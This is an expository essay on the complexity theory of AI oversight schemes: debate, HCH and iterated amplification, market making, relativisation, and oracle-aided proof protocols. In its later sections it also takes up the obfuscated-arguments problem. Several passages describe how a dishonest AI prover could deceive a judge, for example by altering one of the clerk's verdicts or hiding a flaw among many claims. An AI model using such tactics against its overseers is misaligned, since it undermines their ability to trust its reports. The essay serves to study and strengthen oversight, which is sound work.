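2. Bob writes the address of one gate, where he says that Alice's value is wrong. If all her values are right but the final output is 1, which contradicts her claim, he gives the address of the final gate.
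3. The judge reads the address, Alice's value for that gate and the values of the gate's two inputs. Bob wins if the gate's value doesn't follow from its inputs, or if it is the final gate and its value is 1. Otherwise, Alice wins.

If f(x) = 0, Alice can write the true values, and Bob has no error to point to. If f(x) = 1, she must either write a wrong value for some gate or write 1 for the output gate, and Bob can point to that gate.

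For a circuit with 2^20 = 1,048,576 gates, Alice writes more than a million bits. The judge reads only 23, a 20-bit address and three more bits. The address might point to an AND gate for which Alice wrote 1, although she wrote 1 and 0 for its inputs. The judge sees that the output should be 0 and decides for Bob. If the circuit had twice as many gates, the judge would read one more bit.

The number of bits the judge reads can't fall much further for a function that depends on every bit of its input. A judge who reads at most ℓ bits has one possible first bit, two possible second bits, four possible third bits and so on, which gives at most 2^ℓ − 1 different bits the judge could read. If some input bit is not among them, the verdict can't depend on it, even though the correct answer sometimes does. The judge must therefore read more than log₂ n bits in the worst case. For the 10,000-line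 report this means at least 14, one fewer than the debate above uses. A judge who chooses bits at random and may be wrong a third of the time still needs at least log₂ n − 3.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the functions with a debate query complexity of O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class contains the problems a machine can solve in polynomial memory when given advice, a polynomial-length string that is the same for all inputs of a given length.

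For a problem in PSPACE/poly, the debaters first hold an ordinary debate, which a circuit of polynomial size could judge. Alice then writes out the value of every gate in this circuit and Bob points to a mistake, so the judge reads only an address and three values instead of running the circuit. Conversely, a judge who reads at most a × log₂ n bits has fewer than n^a places to look. A table of polynomial size can therefore list the judge's next move after every possible series of answers, and this table serves as the advice.

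According to the paper's conclusion, a million-bit input requires around 20 queries, however hard the problem. That is close to the lower bound, but the theorem doesn't guarantee so few for every problem. If the ordinary judge's circuit has n^5 gates, the method takes 5 × 20 + 3 = 103 bits, which is still far fewer than a million.

Judging the debate may take a person far more effort than reading 23 bits. To use a 20-bit address, the judge must find out what kind of gate it refers to and which two gates feed into it. At 100 gates to a page, the wiring diagram for a million gates would fill 10,000 pages. Someone must also have turned the problem into a circuit beforehand, and the judge has to trust that the circuit computes the right thing, because the debate tests only whether Alice followed it.

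The count also assumes that each bit is already on record. Like a count of oracle queries, it would ignore the time a clerk needs to decide whether a hotel bill is extravagant. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how such questions about human values would change the total, and what happens when the debaters can't see how the judge works. Alice has to write out every gate of the judge's computation to replace it, and nobody has such a circuit for the judgment a clerk has developed over twenty years.

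## What can a polynomial-time person reach by consulting copies and models?

A person could hand parts of a problem to copies of themselves, instead of judging a debate between two parties who each want to win. *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) describes the limit of this idea, in which a person called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "humans consulting HCH".

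Suppose Hugh is the clerk and wants to know how many hotel bills in a 10,000-line report are extravagant. He asks one copy about lines 1 to 5,000 and another about the rest, then adds the two numbers. Each copy splits its range the same way, and after 14 rounds of halving every copy has at most one line to look up and judge.

The splitting of questions has to end at some point. If Hugh passed every question on unchanged, no copy would work out an answer, so the definition would not determine one. If the machine answered "yes", Hugh would repeat "yes" and the machine's prediction would be correct, but the same would be true of "no". Christiano accepts that HCH has several solutions in such cases and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

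### Training a model to replace the copies

Nobody has copies of Hugh, but an AI model might learn to do what the copies would do. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a training method called iterated amplification.

1. The person receives a question, puts subquestions to the current model and combines its answers. At first the model answers at random, so the person can handle only easy questions.
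2. The model learns to give the combined answer by itself.
3. The person now has a better assistant and can answer slightly harder questions, which the model learns in turn.

If all goes well, the model eventually approximates an exponentially large team of copies of the person. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles. In one, the model had to work out where a number ends up after up to 64 rounds of the same shuffle. It learned nearly as fast as a model trained on correct answers, and it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question instead of tens of millions of solved puzzles. But a hand-written program did all the splitting in the person's place, so the experiments didn't test whether people can split up real tasks.

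Hubinger's proofs use an idealised version called imitative amplification. Let H(q, M) be the answer that the person gives to question q with the help of model M. Training minimises the average, over all questions q, of

−log (the probability that M answers q with H(q, M)).

This average reaches its minimum of 0 when M(q) = H(q, M) for every q. This equation is the definition of HCH in symbols, since the model answers each question as the person would when able to consult the model.

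### What it means to access a complexity class

Hubinger (2020), in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, says that a training method accesses a complexity class if, for every problem in the class, the person has a strategy under which any optimal model solves the problem. A strategy is a polynomial-time procedure the person follows for responding to questions during training. A model is optimal if no other model does better by the measure used in training.

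The word "any" excludes strategies like passing every question on unchanged, because a model that always answers "no" would then be optimal too. Here the model is the oracle and the person queries it, unlike in the human-assisted Turing machine. The person may be unable to check the model's final answer, and has reason to trust it only if they know the model is optimal.

### Passing on the whole tape

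A toy machine shows how the proofs work. It reads one of the clerk's cash-advance accounts and accepts if the account begins with an advance (A) followed by a repayment (R). It has three rules and rejects if none applies.

- In state "start", reading A, it writes ✓, moves right and enters state "open".
- In state "open", reading R, it writes ✓, moves left and enters state "back".
- In state "back", reading ✓, it accepts.

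On the account AR, it halts after three steps.

| After step | State | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Head on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | A | R | cell 1 |
| 1 | open | ✓ | R | cell 2 |
| 2 | back | ✓ | ✓ | cell 1 |
| 3 | accept | ✓ | ✓ | cell 1 |

Hugh could run this machine himself, but not one that takes 2^100 steps. In Hubinger's strategy, each copy therefore carries out a single step.

1. Hugh asks a copy whether the machine will accept if it is in state "start" on cell 1 and the tape reads AR.
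2. The copy applies one rule and asks the next copy the same question about state "open", cell 2 and the tape ✓R.
3. That copy applies one rule and asks about state "back", cell 1 and the tape ✓✓.
4. The last copy applies one rule, sees that the machine accepts, and says so. Everyone above repeats the answer.

An optimal model must answer correctly when one step remains, because the person can then finish without help. If it is correct with k steps remaining, it is also correct with k + 1, because the person works out one step, asks the model about the rest, and repeats its answer. By induction, it is correct for any number of steps. The questions serve the same purpose as the notes that Turing's clerk left after every step.

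The chain of copies can be exponentially long, since HCH sets no limit on their number. But every message contains the whole tape, which a polynomial-time person can copy only if its length is polynomial. The strategy can therefore simulate machines with polynomial memory, which gives PSPACE.

This limit has to be measured against the length of the original question. If each copy only had to be fast relative to the length of the message it received, the tape could grow by one cell with every message, and the same strategy would work for every machine that halts.

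### Asking about one cell at a time

A machine that runs for exponential time may fill an exponentially long tape, which no copy could write down. The copies can still ask about small parts of the computation. A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* sketched a strategy of this kind, and Hubinger published a similar proof in July 2020. The copies ask only two kinds of question:

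- What state is the machine in after step i, and which cell is its head on?
- What symbol is in cell j after step i?

If i is 0, the copy reads the answer off the input. Otherwise, the copy asks two questions about step i − 1. To find the machine's new state and head position, they ask for its old state and head position, then for the symbol in that cell, and apply the rule. To find the symbol in cell j, they ask where the head was and what cell j contained. The symbol is unchanged unless the head was on cell j, in which case the rule gives the new symbol.

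In the toy example, Hugh asks for the state after step 3. The copy who receives this question learns that after step 2 the machine was in state "back" on cell 1, which contained ✓, so the answer is "accept". Another copy, asked what cell 1 contained after step 2, learns that the head was on cell 2 just before that step, so cell 1 must have kept its symbol from step 1. Yet another copy works out that the machine read an A there in step 1 and wrote ✓.

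All these messages are short, because a step number as large as a trillion has only 13 digits. To choose which step to ask about, Hugh can calculate an upper limit on the machine's running time from the length of the input, and ask for the state after that many steps. This strategy works for every machine that halts in exponential time, so Hugh can solve every problem in EXP.

Each question leads to two more, so the three-step run uses 15 copies besides Hugh, and a 100-step run uses more than 10^30. But a 100-step run involves only about 10,000 different questions, and a model has to learn just one answer to each.

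HCH with short messages can't go beyond EXP, as long as no chain of questions loops or continues forever. There are only exponentially many messages of polynomial length, so an exponential-time machine can fill in a table of answers to all the questions that matter. Alternating machines with polynomial memory have the same limit.

### Messages with pointers

HCH with short messages is called weak HCH. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018) describes strong HCH, in which the copies can also talk to one another directly and read and write a shared memory. Hubinger's proof uses pointers for the same purpose. A pointer is a short label for a text of any length, which may itself contain pointers. A copy can pass on a pointer without reading the text.

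Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives the example of sorting a list with a million entries when each worker has 15 minutes. Nobody could give the list to the first worker without pointers, which are labels that let the worker open only as much of the list as they need.

After step 1 of the toy run, a copy might receive the note "State open, reading R. To the left: #1. To the right: #2." Label #1 refers to a ✓ with nothing beyond it, and #2 refers to blank tape. The copy replaces R with ✓ and moves left by opening #1 to see what the machine reads next. They then create label #3 for "✓, then #2" and write their own note, "State back, reading ✓. To the left: nothing. To the right: #3."

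The note stays short however long the tape is, because a copy opens only the label next to the head. The copies therefore don't need to keep track of step numbers. As long as nobody alters the text behind a label, the strategy works for every machine that always halts, which gives R. For a machine that runs for ever, the chain of questions never ends, and "accept" and "reject" are both consistent answers.

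### Other ways to train the model

Imitative amplification is one of several methods in which a person trains a model with the model's own help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) compares it with others, including recursive reward modelling. The strategies above carry over to three further methods.

In approval-based amplification, the person grades the model's answer. If the grade depends on how close the answer is to H(q, M), the model does best by answering exactly H(q, M), so the optimum is the same as for imitation. In recursive reward modelling, one model learns to predict the person's grades and another learns to get high grades. With the same grading rule, this method also has the same optimum, although Jan Leike and colleagues had proved only that it reaches NP.

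Market making uses two models. One predicts what the person will conclude, and the other looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Training is complete when no argument can change it. In Hubinger's proof with pointers, the person accepts only arguments that give one step of the machine and, unless the machine then halts, the first model's prediction about what follows. With one step remaining, the person can check the whole argument, so a correct argument would change a wrong prediction. The prediction with two steps remaining relies on the prediction with one step remaining, so once training is complete it must be correct too, and so on back to the start.

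| Method | What the model learns to do | Class without pointers | Class with pointers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | Answer as the person would alone | P | – |
| Debate | Win the judge's verdict | PSPACE | – |
| Imitative amplification | Answer as the person would with the model's help | EXP | R |
| Approval-based amplification | Earn high grades from a person who has the model's help | EXP | – |
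| Recursive reward modelling | Earn high grades from a model of that person's grading | EXP | – |
| Market making | Predict a conclusion that no argument can change | EXP | R |
| Debate with cross-examination | Win when the opponent can question earlier copies | NEXP | – |

A dash means that Hubinger gives no result. He presents every class in the table as a lower bound. A later proof may show that a method reaches a larger class, so the table does not rank the methods. For example, he first proved PSPACE for both kinds of amplification and for recursive reward modelling, and then raised all three to EXP.

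### Can anyone build an optimal model?

All these theorems concern optimal models. One commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that nobody can build such a model, and that this undermines the case for the methods' safety.

1. We can't build physical machines that solve problems outside P.
2. An optimal model trained by HCH, debate, market making or recursive reward modelling would solve such problems.
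3. We therefore can't build an optimal model.
4. Existing arguments that these methods are safe are about optimal models.
5. Those arguments therefore don't show that the models we can build would be safe.

Step 1 is false if taken literally, because an ordinary laptop can solve small instances of problems outside P. The commenter explained that "can" meant "can in practice". Step 2 relies on the unproved assumption that P ≠ PSPACE for ordinary debate, but needs no unproved assumption for the methods that reach EXP. Hubinger therefore also strengthened the objection by raising the lower bounds from PSPACE to EXP.

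Christiano's definitions lead to a similar conclusion. He describes a version of HCH in which a particular prediction algorithm takes the place of the copies, and notes that this version can't be more capable than the algorithm. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, so does the trained system, whatever class the ideal HCH reaches.

A model that is close to optimal may still be useless on the problems in the theorem. Suppose a model learns to pass the tape along, but at each link has a one in a thousand chance of reversing the answer it should repeat. On average it does very well in training. But over a chain of 10,000 links, the chance that every link is correct is about one in 22,000, and the final yes or no is right only about half the time.

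Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum may not apply to real models. He didn't think this was necessarily bad news for the methods, but said researchers would need guarantees that also hold away from the optimum. Shah compared the theorems to convergence proofs in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. He trusts a learning algorithm more if it would provably find the best policy with unlimited data and computing power, even though it will never have them.

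That is a good reason to prefer one training method over another, but it doesn't answer the objection about safety, because a convergence proof doesn't describe what a system does before it converges. In his overview, Hubinger distinguishes outer alignment (whether the training objective is the right one) from inner alignment (whether the trained model pursues that objective). A theorem about optimal models can help only with outer alignment.

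### People as parts of a machine

Shah also objected that the proofs rely on people simulating Turing machines, which is not how he expects anyone to use these methods. He finds the PSPACE proof for debate more convincing because the debaters narrow down their disagreement, which is also why one might expect debate to reward honesty in practice.

Hubinger replied that his proofs are best read as something like analogies, which help us understand how powerful the methods are in theory. Shah also values such analogies for showing how a method could outperform the person. In these analogies, the person can't take in the whole computation but can answer a small question about it, given the answers to other small questions.

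The proof with questions about single cells comes closest to the intended use. Christiano and colleagues want people to answer questions about documents too long for them to read, such as a hundred-page design, by asking about smaller and smaller parts. Some questions are harder to split this way than others. Zhu gives translation as a difficult case, because people have little explicit knowledge of how they translate.

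In all three proofs, however, the copies only look up rules in a table. Christiano proposed HCH as the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment", but a copy who advances an unknown machine by one step makes no judgement about what the machine is for. Zhu lists it as an open problem whether people can safely split up every task we care about without in effect building an AI out of "human transistors". If the copies refuse to carry out steps whose purpose they don't understand, the proofs no longer apply. Christiano recognises that a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect the person's interests.

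The theorems also don't show what a limited number of copies could do. A reader asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person works for one day and may ask ten questions of the level below. That comes to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that such a tree could get from no knowledge of calculus to roughly general relativity, at least if the messages may contain pointers. He said most people are less optimistic. The reader doubted it because no one can become fluent in calculus in one day.

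## Which results still hold when the person is a black box?

In the proofs about debate and HCH, the person can follow any fast written procedure. If the procedure depends on the person's own judgement, it has to include the instruction "ask the person", which is a query to an oracle. A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The theorem that debate reaches PSPACE relativises, but IP = PSPACE, the corresponding theorem for a judge and a single prover, does not.

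### One prover and a judge who knows the rules

In an interactive proof, one prover, Alice, tries to convince a polynomial-time judge, who can question her and toss coins. She can convince the judge if her claim is true, but if it is false, the judge rejects it with high probability, whatever she says. IP is the class of problems that have such a protocol. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan. A judge who tosses coins can therefore decide the same problems with one untrusted prover as with two debaters.

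The method rewrites the rule as a polynomial. Suppose an office passes a claim if it has a receipt or a manager's signature. Let r be 1 if there is a receipt and 0 if not, and define s the same way for the signature. The polynomial p(r, s) = r + s − rs is 1 when the claim passes and 0 when it doesn't. Alice says three of the four combinations pass.

1. Alice sends a formula for the number of passing combinations at each value of r, which is g(r) = r + 1. The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
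2. The judge picks a random number for r, say 5, and finds that g(5) = 6. Alice now has to show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = 6.
3. She sends the formula h(s) = 5 − 4s for p(5, s). The judge checks that h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
4. The judge picks a random number for s, say 7, and finds that h(7) = −23. The rule's own polynomial gives p(5, 7) = 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so the judge accepts.

If Alice had said that all four combinations pass, she would have needed a false formula in step 1, such as 2r + 1. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so her formula almost certainly gives a wrong number at a random r. She then has to defend that number with another false formula. The judge does the arithmetic modulo a large prime so that the random numbers come from a finite range. With a prime near 2^60, Alice's chance of going undetected is below one in 10^17.

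A rule with 40 yes-or-no features has about a trillion combinations, but the protocol takes only 40 rounds. More complicated rules give curves instead of straight lines, and two different curves of low degree still meet at only a few points. Shamir's proof adds steps for claims that alternate "there is" and "for every", as in the Formula Game.

### A single altered answer

In step 4 the judge calculated p(5, 7) from the rule. A judge who has only the clerk can ask about claims with or without a receipt, but "r = 5" doesn't describe any claim. The clerk's answers do determine the number. If f(r, s) is 1 when the clerk passes a claim and 0 otherwise, then

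p(5, 7) = 24 f(0, 0) − 30 f(1, 0) − 28 f(0, 1) + 35 f(1, 1).

But this takes all four answers, and with 40 features it would take a trillion. The judge can't ask that many questions or take Alice's word for the result.

This shows only that Shamir's method fails. Fortnow and Sipser had already proved in 1988 that, for a suitable oracle, every method fails. Suppose Alice truthfully claims that the clerk would pass all 2^40 combinations of 40 features, and her messages convince a judge who puts 1,000 questions to the clerk. Now replace the clerk with one who refuses a single combination, chosen so that the chance of the judge asking about it is below one in a billion. Alice's claim is now false, but she can still convince the judge by behaving exactly as before. A machine with polynomial memory, however, can check the claim by trying every combination in turn. With Fortnow and Sipser's oracle,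 IP is therefore smaller than PSPACE. Chang and colleagues proved in 1994 that the same is true for a random oracle, with probability 1.

More provers don't help if they are all on the same side. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that a judge who questions two provers separately can decide every problem in NEXP, even if the provers agreed on their lies beforehand. That theorem also fails with an oracle, because both provers can give the same answers after the change of clerk as they did before it. But if Alice has an opponent, Bob, he can name the combination the clerk refuses, and the judge can check it by asking the clerk one question.

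The debate theorem still holds for the same reason. In both the Formula Game and the halving proof, the judge makes only one small check at the end, and that check may include questions to the clerk. These questions must have polynomial length, since Alice couldn't copy out a longer one for the judge. Debate with cross-examination still reaches NEXP on the same condition. The HCH strategies also carry over, since each copy performs one step and that step may be a question.

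### Does a result have to relativise?

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes a claim by the alignment team at the UK government's AI Security Institute that an interactive proof result must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The team's argument, from 2025, is that the judges in AI safety are people. We can ask people questions, but we have no formula for their judgement into which we could substitute numbers such as 5 and 7.

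This is a sensible test for a new protocol, but it is stricter than necessary because "whatever that oracle is" includes oracles unlike any person. IP = PSPACE still holds if the oracle only answers questions that a machine with polynomial memory could answer itself. When a theorem does not relativise, anyone applying it to the clerk has to say how the clerk differs from the oracles for which the theorem is false.

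The test also doesn't apply when the judge is a program with known code. Chen and colleagues mention work by Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum on "self-proving models", which give an answer and then prove to such a program that the answer is correct.

### Checking a long computation with few questions

In the theorems so far, the judge has polynomial time and the problem may take exponential time. Overseeing an AI system raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Suppose an AI system, Alice, has gone through a 10,000-line report and calculated, to the cent, how much the office should reimburse. The total depends on the clerk's verdict on each line. Anyone could check the total by asking the clerk 10,000 questions, but the purpose of using Alice was to avoid that.

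Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that, with a random oracle, no protocol with one prover gives short checks for all computations. This holds even if the judge and prover can have a long conversation and the protocol has to be secure only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues attribute the problem to computations whose output depends on every answer the oracle gives.

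The exact total shows why. Suppose the clerk's verdicts are as unpredictable as coin flips. Alice picks a line at random, reverses the clerk's verdict on it, and proves the resulting false total just as an honest prover would prove a true one. If the judge asks the clerk about 100 lines, there is a 1% chance that the altered line is among them. If it isn't, the judge sees exactly what they would see if the total were correct. To catch Alice 99% of the time, the judge would have to ask about 9,900 lines.

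Every way around this result adds a guarantee. In debate, the guarantee is an honest opponent. Bob can name the line that Alice altered, so the judge needs to ask the clerk only one question. Chen and colleagues object that this requires two AI systems with equal abilities, one of which is truthful, and that this may not be realistic. Their own protocols use a single prover, with guarantees about the computation or the oracle.

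### Robust computations

A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when someone alters at most a share ε of the oracle's answers. The exact total isn't robust, because one altered verdict changes it. The question "does the clerk refuse more than 5% of the lines?" may be robust. If the clerk refuses 8%, altering 1% of the verdicts leaves the share between 7% and 9%, so the answer is still yes. But the definition covers every possible input, so the question is 1%-robust only if no report has a refusal share within about a percentage point of the threshold.

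Robustness allows spot checks. In the simplest protocol from Chen and colleagues, Alice proves her claim as follows.

1. She lists all the questions the program asks and all the clerk's answers. She then sends the judge a short fingerprint of the list, computed so that she can't feasibly find a different list with the same fingerprint.
2. She proves that she knows a list with this fingerprint and that the program gives the claimed output when it takes its answers from the list. The clerk plays no part in this claim, so a standard cryptographic proof will do.
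3. The judge picks random places in the list. Alice reveals the entries there, along with evidence that they match the fingerprint.
4. The judge puts the same questions to the clerk and accepts if all the answers agree.

If more than 1% of the listed answers are false, 460 random checks will find at least one false answer 99% of the time. If at most 1% are false, the output is right even if the checks miss them. The judge would still need only 460 questions for a report of a million lines.

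The table gives the requirements of the four protocols, leaving out constants, logarithmic factors, and factors for the length of a query and the level of cryptographic security. The computation has an input of length n and makes ℓ queries, and D is the length of its longest chain of operations. If some queries depend on earlier answers, d is the number of levels of dependence. In the protocols that are secure against any prover, a false claim succeeds with probability at most 2^−σ.

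| What the theorem assumes | Secure against | Queries to the oracle | Judge's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust computation, all questions fixed in advance | any prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| ε-robust computation | any prover | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| ε-robust computation | polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | 1 |
| Oracle is a low-degree polynomial | polynomial-time provers | 1 | n | 1 |

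Fingerprints don't work against a prover with unlimited computing power, who could find a second list with the same fingerprint. The protocols in the first two rows use an interactive proof of proximity instead. The judge reads only a few entries of the list, but will almost certainly reject any list that differs in more than a share ε of its entries from every list that gives the claimed output. The judge then checks those entries with the clerk, and Alice proves separately that they contain the questions the program really asks. If questions depend on earlier answers, Alice and the judge repeat this for each level, working backwards. Alice has to send a checksum of every level at the start so that she can't change a list between levels.

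Security against any prover requires more of the judge's time, because εℓD still grows with the number of queries. A computation that is 1%-robust is also 0.1%-robust, so the judge can choose the smaller ε. For a million queries, this cuts εℓ from 10,000 to 1,000 but raises 1/ε from 100 to 1,000.

When questions depend on earlier answers, altering one answer can change every question after it. Chen and colleagues' definition allows for this. After each alteration, the program asks whatever questions now follow, and the oracle's true answers to those don't count as altered, but the output must still stay the same. The search for a wrong running total fails this test, because one false answer among its 14 can send it into the wrong half of the report.

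Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing each question or by taking the majority answer of several people. This protects against scattered mistakes but doesn't make the exact total robust enough for short checks. If 29 people judge each of the 10,000 lines, Alice needs to alter only 15 of the 290,000 answers to reverse the verdict on one line. The computation tolerates 14 alterations, or about 0.005% of the answers, so 1/ε is about 20,700. The judge would need more than the 10,000 questions it takes to ask one clerk about every line. Adding people doesn't change this, because the total number of answers grows as fast as the number Alice must alter.

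### Oracles that are polynomials

The theorem in the table's last row uses a low-degree polynomial as its oracle, so the oracle is defined at points such as r = 5 and s = 7. The theorem therefore doesn't need a robust computation.

Alice encodes the program's questions in one polynomial, G, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on. She encodes the answers in another polynomial, F, in the same way, and sends a fingerprint of each polynomial. She proves that the program gives the claimed output with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random number u, Alice reveals G(u) and F(u), and the judge asks the oracle the single question G(u) and compares its answer with F(u). If F is wrong about even one of the program's questions, the two answers differ at nearly every u, just as two different lines differ nearly everywhere. With 10,000 questions and an oracle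 of degree 20, they can match at no more than about 200,000 values of u. If the judge picks from 2^60 numbers, the chance of missing the error is below one in five trillion.

Any database of yes-or-no entries can be extended to such a polynomial, and Chen and colleagues give the web as an example. But somebody has to calculate the extension and answer questions about it, and a single value of the extension can depend on every entry in the database. Chen and colleagues present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

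### Signed answers

In the protocol from Chiesa and colleagues, the clerk signs each question and answer with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

Alice puts all 10,000 questions to the clerk and keeps the signed answers. She then claims to have a list of validly signed answers that lead the program to this total. A program with known code can test the signatures, so an ordinary cryptographic proof works again, and it is short enough that the judge can check it without reading the list or consulting the clerk. To prove a false total, Alice would have to forge at least one signature. The method works for every computation, including the exact total. Chiesa and Tromer introduced it for random oracles in 2010.

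Signatures make more work for the clerk, however. Only the clerk can sign, so the clerk has to give all 10,000 answers in person. In the protocol with spot checks, Alice could fill in her list using a very accurate model of the clerk, and the clerk would only have to answer the judge's 460 questions. Signatures therefore save work for whoever checks the result, especially when many people need to check it, but they don't reduce the amount of human judgement required.

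### Checking claims about secret data

Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in privacy. An employer may need to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights, which depends on a physician's judgement of medical records that the employer shouldn't see. A company may want to prove that it has designed a promising drug without revealing the molecule. A proof is zero-knowledge if the judge learns only that the claim is true. For ordinary computations in NP, cryptographers have known how to construct such proofs since the 1980s.

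Chiesa and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general with an oracle, even if the judge may take far longer than the original computation. Their proof uses a table with m columns and 2^m rows, which Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had used for the result on short checks. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a laboratory test. The entries are independent coin flips, and a 0 means that the molecule passed the test. The company claims that some molecule passes every test, so its secret is the label of a row of zeros. A row is all zeros with probability 2^−m, so trying rows at random is hopeless when m is large. About 37% of tables have no such row.

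The table below shows, for m = 2, the laboratory's real results and a version in which a cheating company has altered one row.

| Molecule | Real results | Altered results |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 01 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 10 | 1, 0 | **0, 0** |
| 11 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

1. In the real table no molecule passes both tests, so the company's claim is false. The company picks molecule 10 at random, pretends that it passed, and follows the honest procedure for proving the claim.
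2. The judge can query the real laboratory and should reject the claim.
3. If the altered results were the real ones, the claim would be true, the company's messages would be the same, and the judge should accept.
4. The two situations differ only in the row for molecule 10. A judge who gives the right verdict in both must therefore ask the laboratory about that row.
5. To ask about it, the judge has to name the molecule. In the situation where the claim is true, the judge has therefore learned the secret.

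For large m, three probabilities must add up to at least 36%: that the judge rejects an honest company, that the judge accepts a false claim, and that someone with the judge's notes can recover a molecule that passes. If the first two are 1% each, the third is at least 34%. So the proof rules out zero-knowledge protocols, and also protocols that reveal some facts about the molecule but reliably keep the whole of it secret.

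A second AI system doesn't help here, although it does make short checks possible. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can tell it to the judge. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the judge can pool what they see, so we can treat them as a single judge who argues with Alice and then gives a verdict. The debate guarantees that this combined judge accepts her true claims and rejects her false ones. If the debate also kept the secret from both of them, it would give a one-prover protocol that keeps the secret, and the table shows that none exists.

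Signatures remove the obstacle because they let the judge check that an answer is genuine without repeating the question. Every signed question names the molecule, so instead of handing over its signed results, the company gives a zero-knowledge proof that it has a complete set of them and that they support the claim. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every oracle-aided computation, as long as there are suitable hash functions (the functions that produce the fingerprints) that stay secure when an attacker can query the oracle. Anyone who has to sign an answer about the molecule, including the laboratory, still sees it.

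### Which guarantees could a person supply?

Whether one debater is honest depends on how people train the AI systems, and whether a computation is robust depends mostly on what the program does with the answers, so neither guarantee concerns the person. An office can make its computation more robust by asking for an approximate total, but it needs the exact total when it has to pay the bill.

Nothing suggests that human judgement is a low-degree polynomial in any useful sense. The clerk's verdicts on claims described by 40 yes-or-no features fit a polynomial in which no variable has a power above 1, but so would any set of verdicts. The protocol also needs someone to evaluate that polynomial at points that don't correspond to any claim, and the clerk has no opinion about those. A machine-learning model of the clerk might have the right form, but the proof would then be about the model's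 answers, not the clerk's.

A person can sign answers with a device such as a smart card, and Chiesa and colleagues expect physicians and laboratories to do so. They assume that signers keep the key secret and sign only genuine answers. Like any standard oracle, the signer must also be consistent. If a clerk makes independent errors one time in ten, Alice can ask about an improper line 29 times and have a 95% chance of getting at least one signed "pass". She can put that answer in her list and discard the others, and every signature in the list will be valid. The clerk can prevent this by recording each answer and returning it whenever the question is repeated. An exact match is enough to recognise a repeat, because the program determines the wording of each question.

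## What happens when the debaters' computing power is limited too?

When Alice lies in a debate, Bob has to find the lie. Under the PSPACE theorem he can, because both debaters have unlimited computing power. Real AI systems have limited power, so a dishonest debater can make a false argument in which neither side can find the mistake. Researchers have since designed protocols for debaters with limited power, but each works only for certain kinds of argument.

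### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), called this the obfuscated-arguments problem. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but factoring numbers like it is so hard that a common encryption method relies on the difficulty. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime.

1. If the number had factors, one of them would be no larger than its square root, which is about 2^1024. Alice divides the numbers up to that point into two ranges and claims that neither contains a factor.
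2. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but not which one. He picks a range at random.
3. Alice divides that range in two and makes the same claim about each half, and so on.

After about 1,024 rounds, one number is left. The judge tries it and almost certainly finds that it is not a factor, so Alice wins. Bob's chance of reaching the factor by guessing is about one in 2^1024. If he could always pick the right half, he could factor RSA-2048 quickly.

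The judge can't solve this by ruling for Bob whenever he reports a flaw that he can't locate. A dishonest Bob could say the same about a correct argument, such as a long proof that the fast tests are reliable. In both debates, the judge sees one debater vouch for a long argument and the other say that it contains a flaw, and the step the judge checks will almost certainly be correct.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because Bob could explain that finding factors is much harder than testing for primes. But they could construct similar arguments for every physics puzzle in their debate experiments, and found no reliable way to tell these from honest ones. Honest arguments can also be long and need every step to be right. One of theirs had reached about 30 claims with less than half of it written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side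 with the honest debater on the final claims.

They also give a recipe for hiding the flaw in an argument for any false claim F. Alice picks three unrelated statements, A, B and C, that neither debater can settle and that are each as likely to be true as false. She argues for F from "A" and "if A, then F", and supports those two with four further claims:

1. If B, then A.
2. If claim 1 is true, then A.
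3. If C, then "if A, then F".
4. If claim 3 is true, then "if A, then F".

Claims 1 and 2 together imply A, and claims 3 and 4 together imply "if A, then F", so all four imply F. Since F is false, the four claims can't all be true. In logic, "if X, then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so exactly one of the four is false.

| The facts | The false claim |
|---|---|
| A is false, B is true | 1 |
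| A is false, B is false | 2 |
| A is true, C is true | 3 |
| A is true, C is false | 4 |

Each claim has a one in four chance of being the false one. Alice can split the claims again in the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the proof checker may toss coins and has a small chance of error. Debate would then do little more than check a proof written out in full. They thought a judge could still trust an argument if it was short enough for random checks to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contained many flaws. Later protocols use both ideas.

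### Writing out every step

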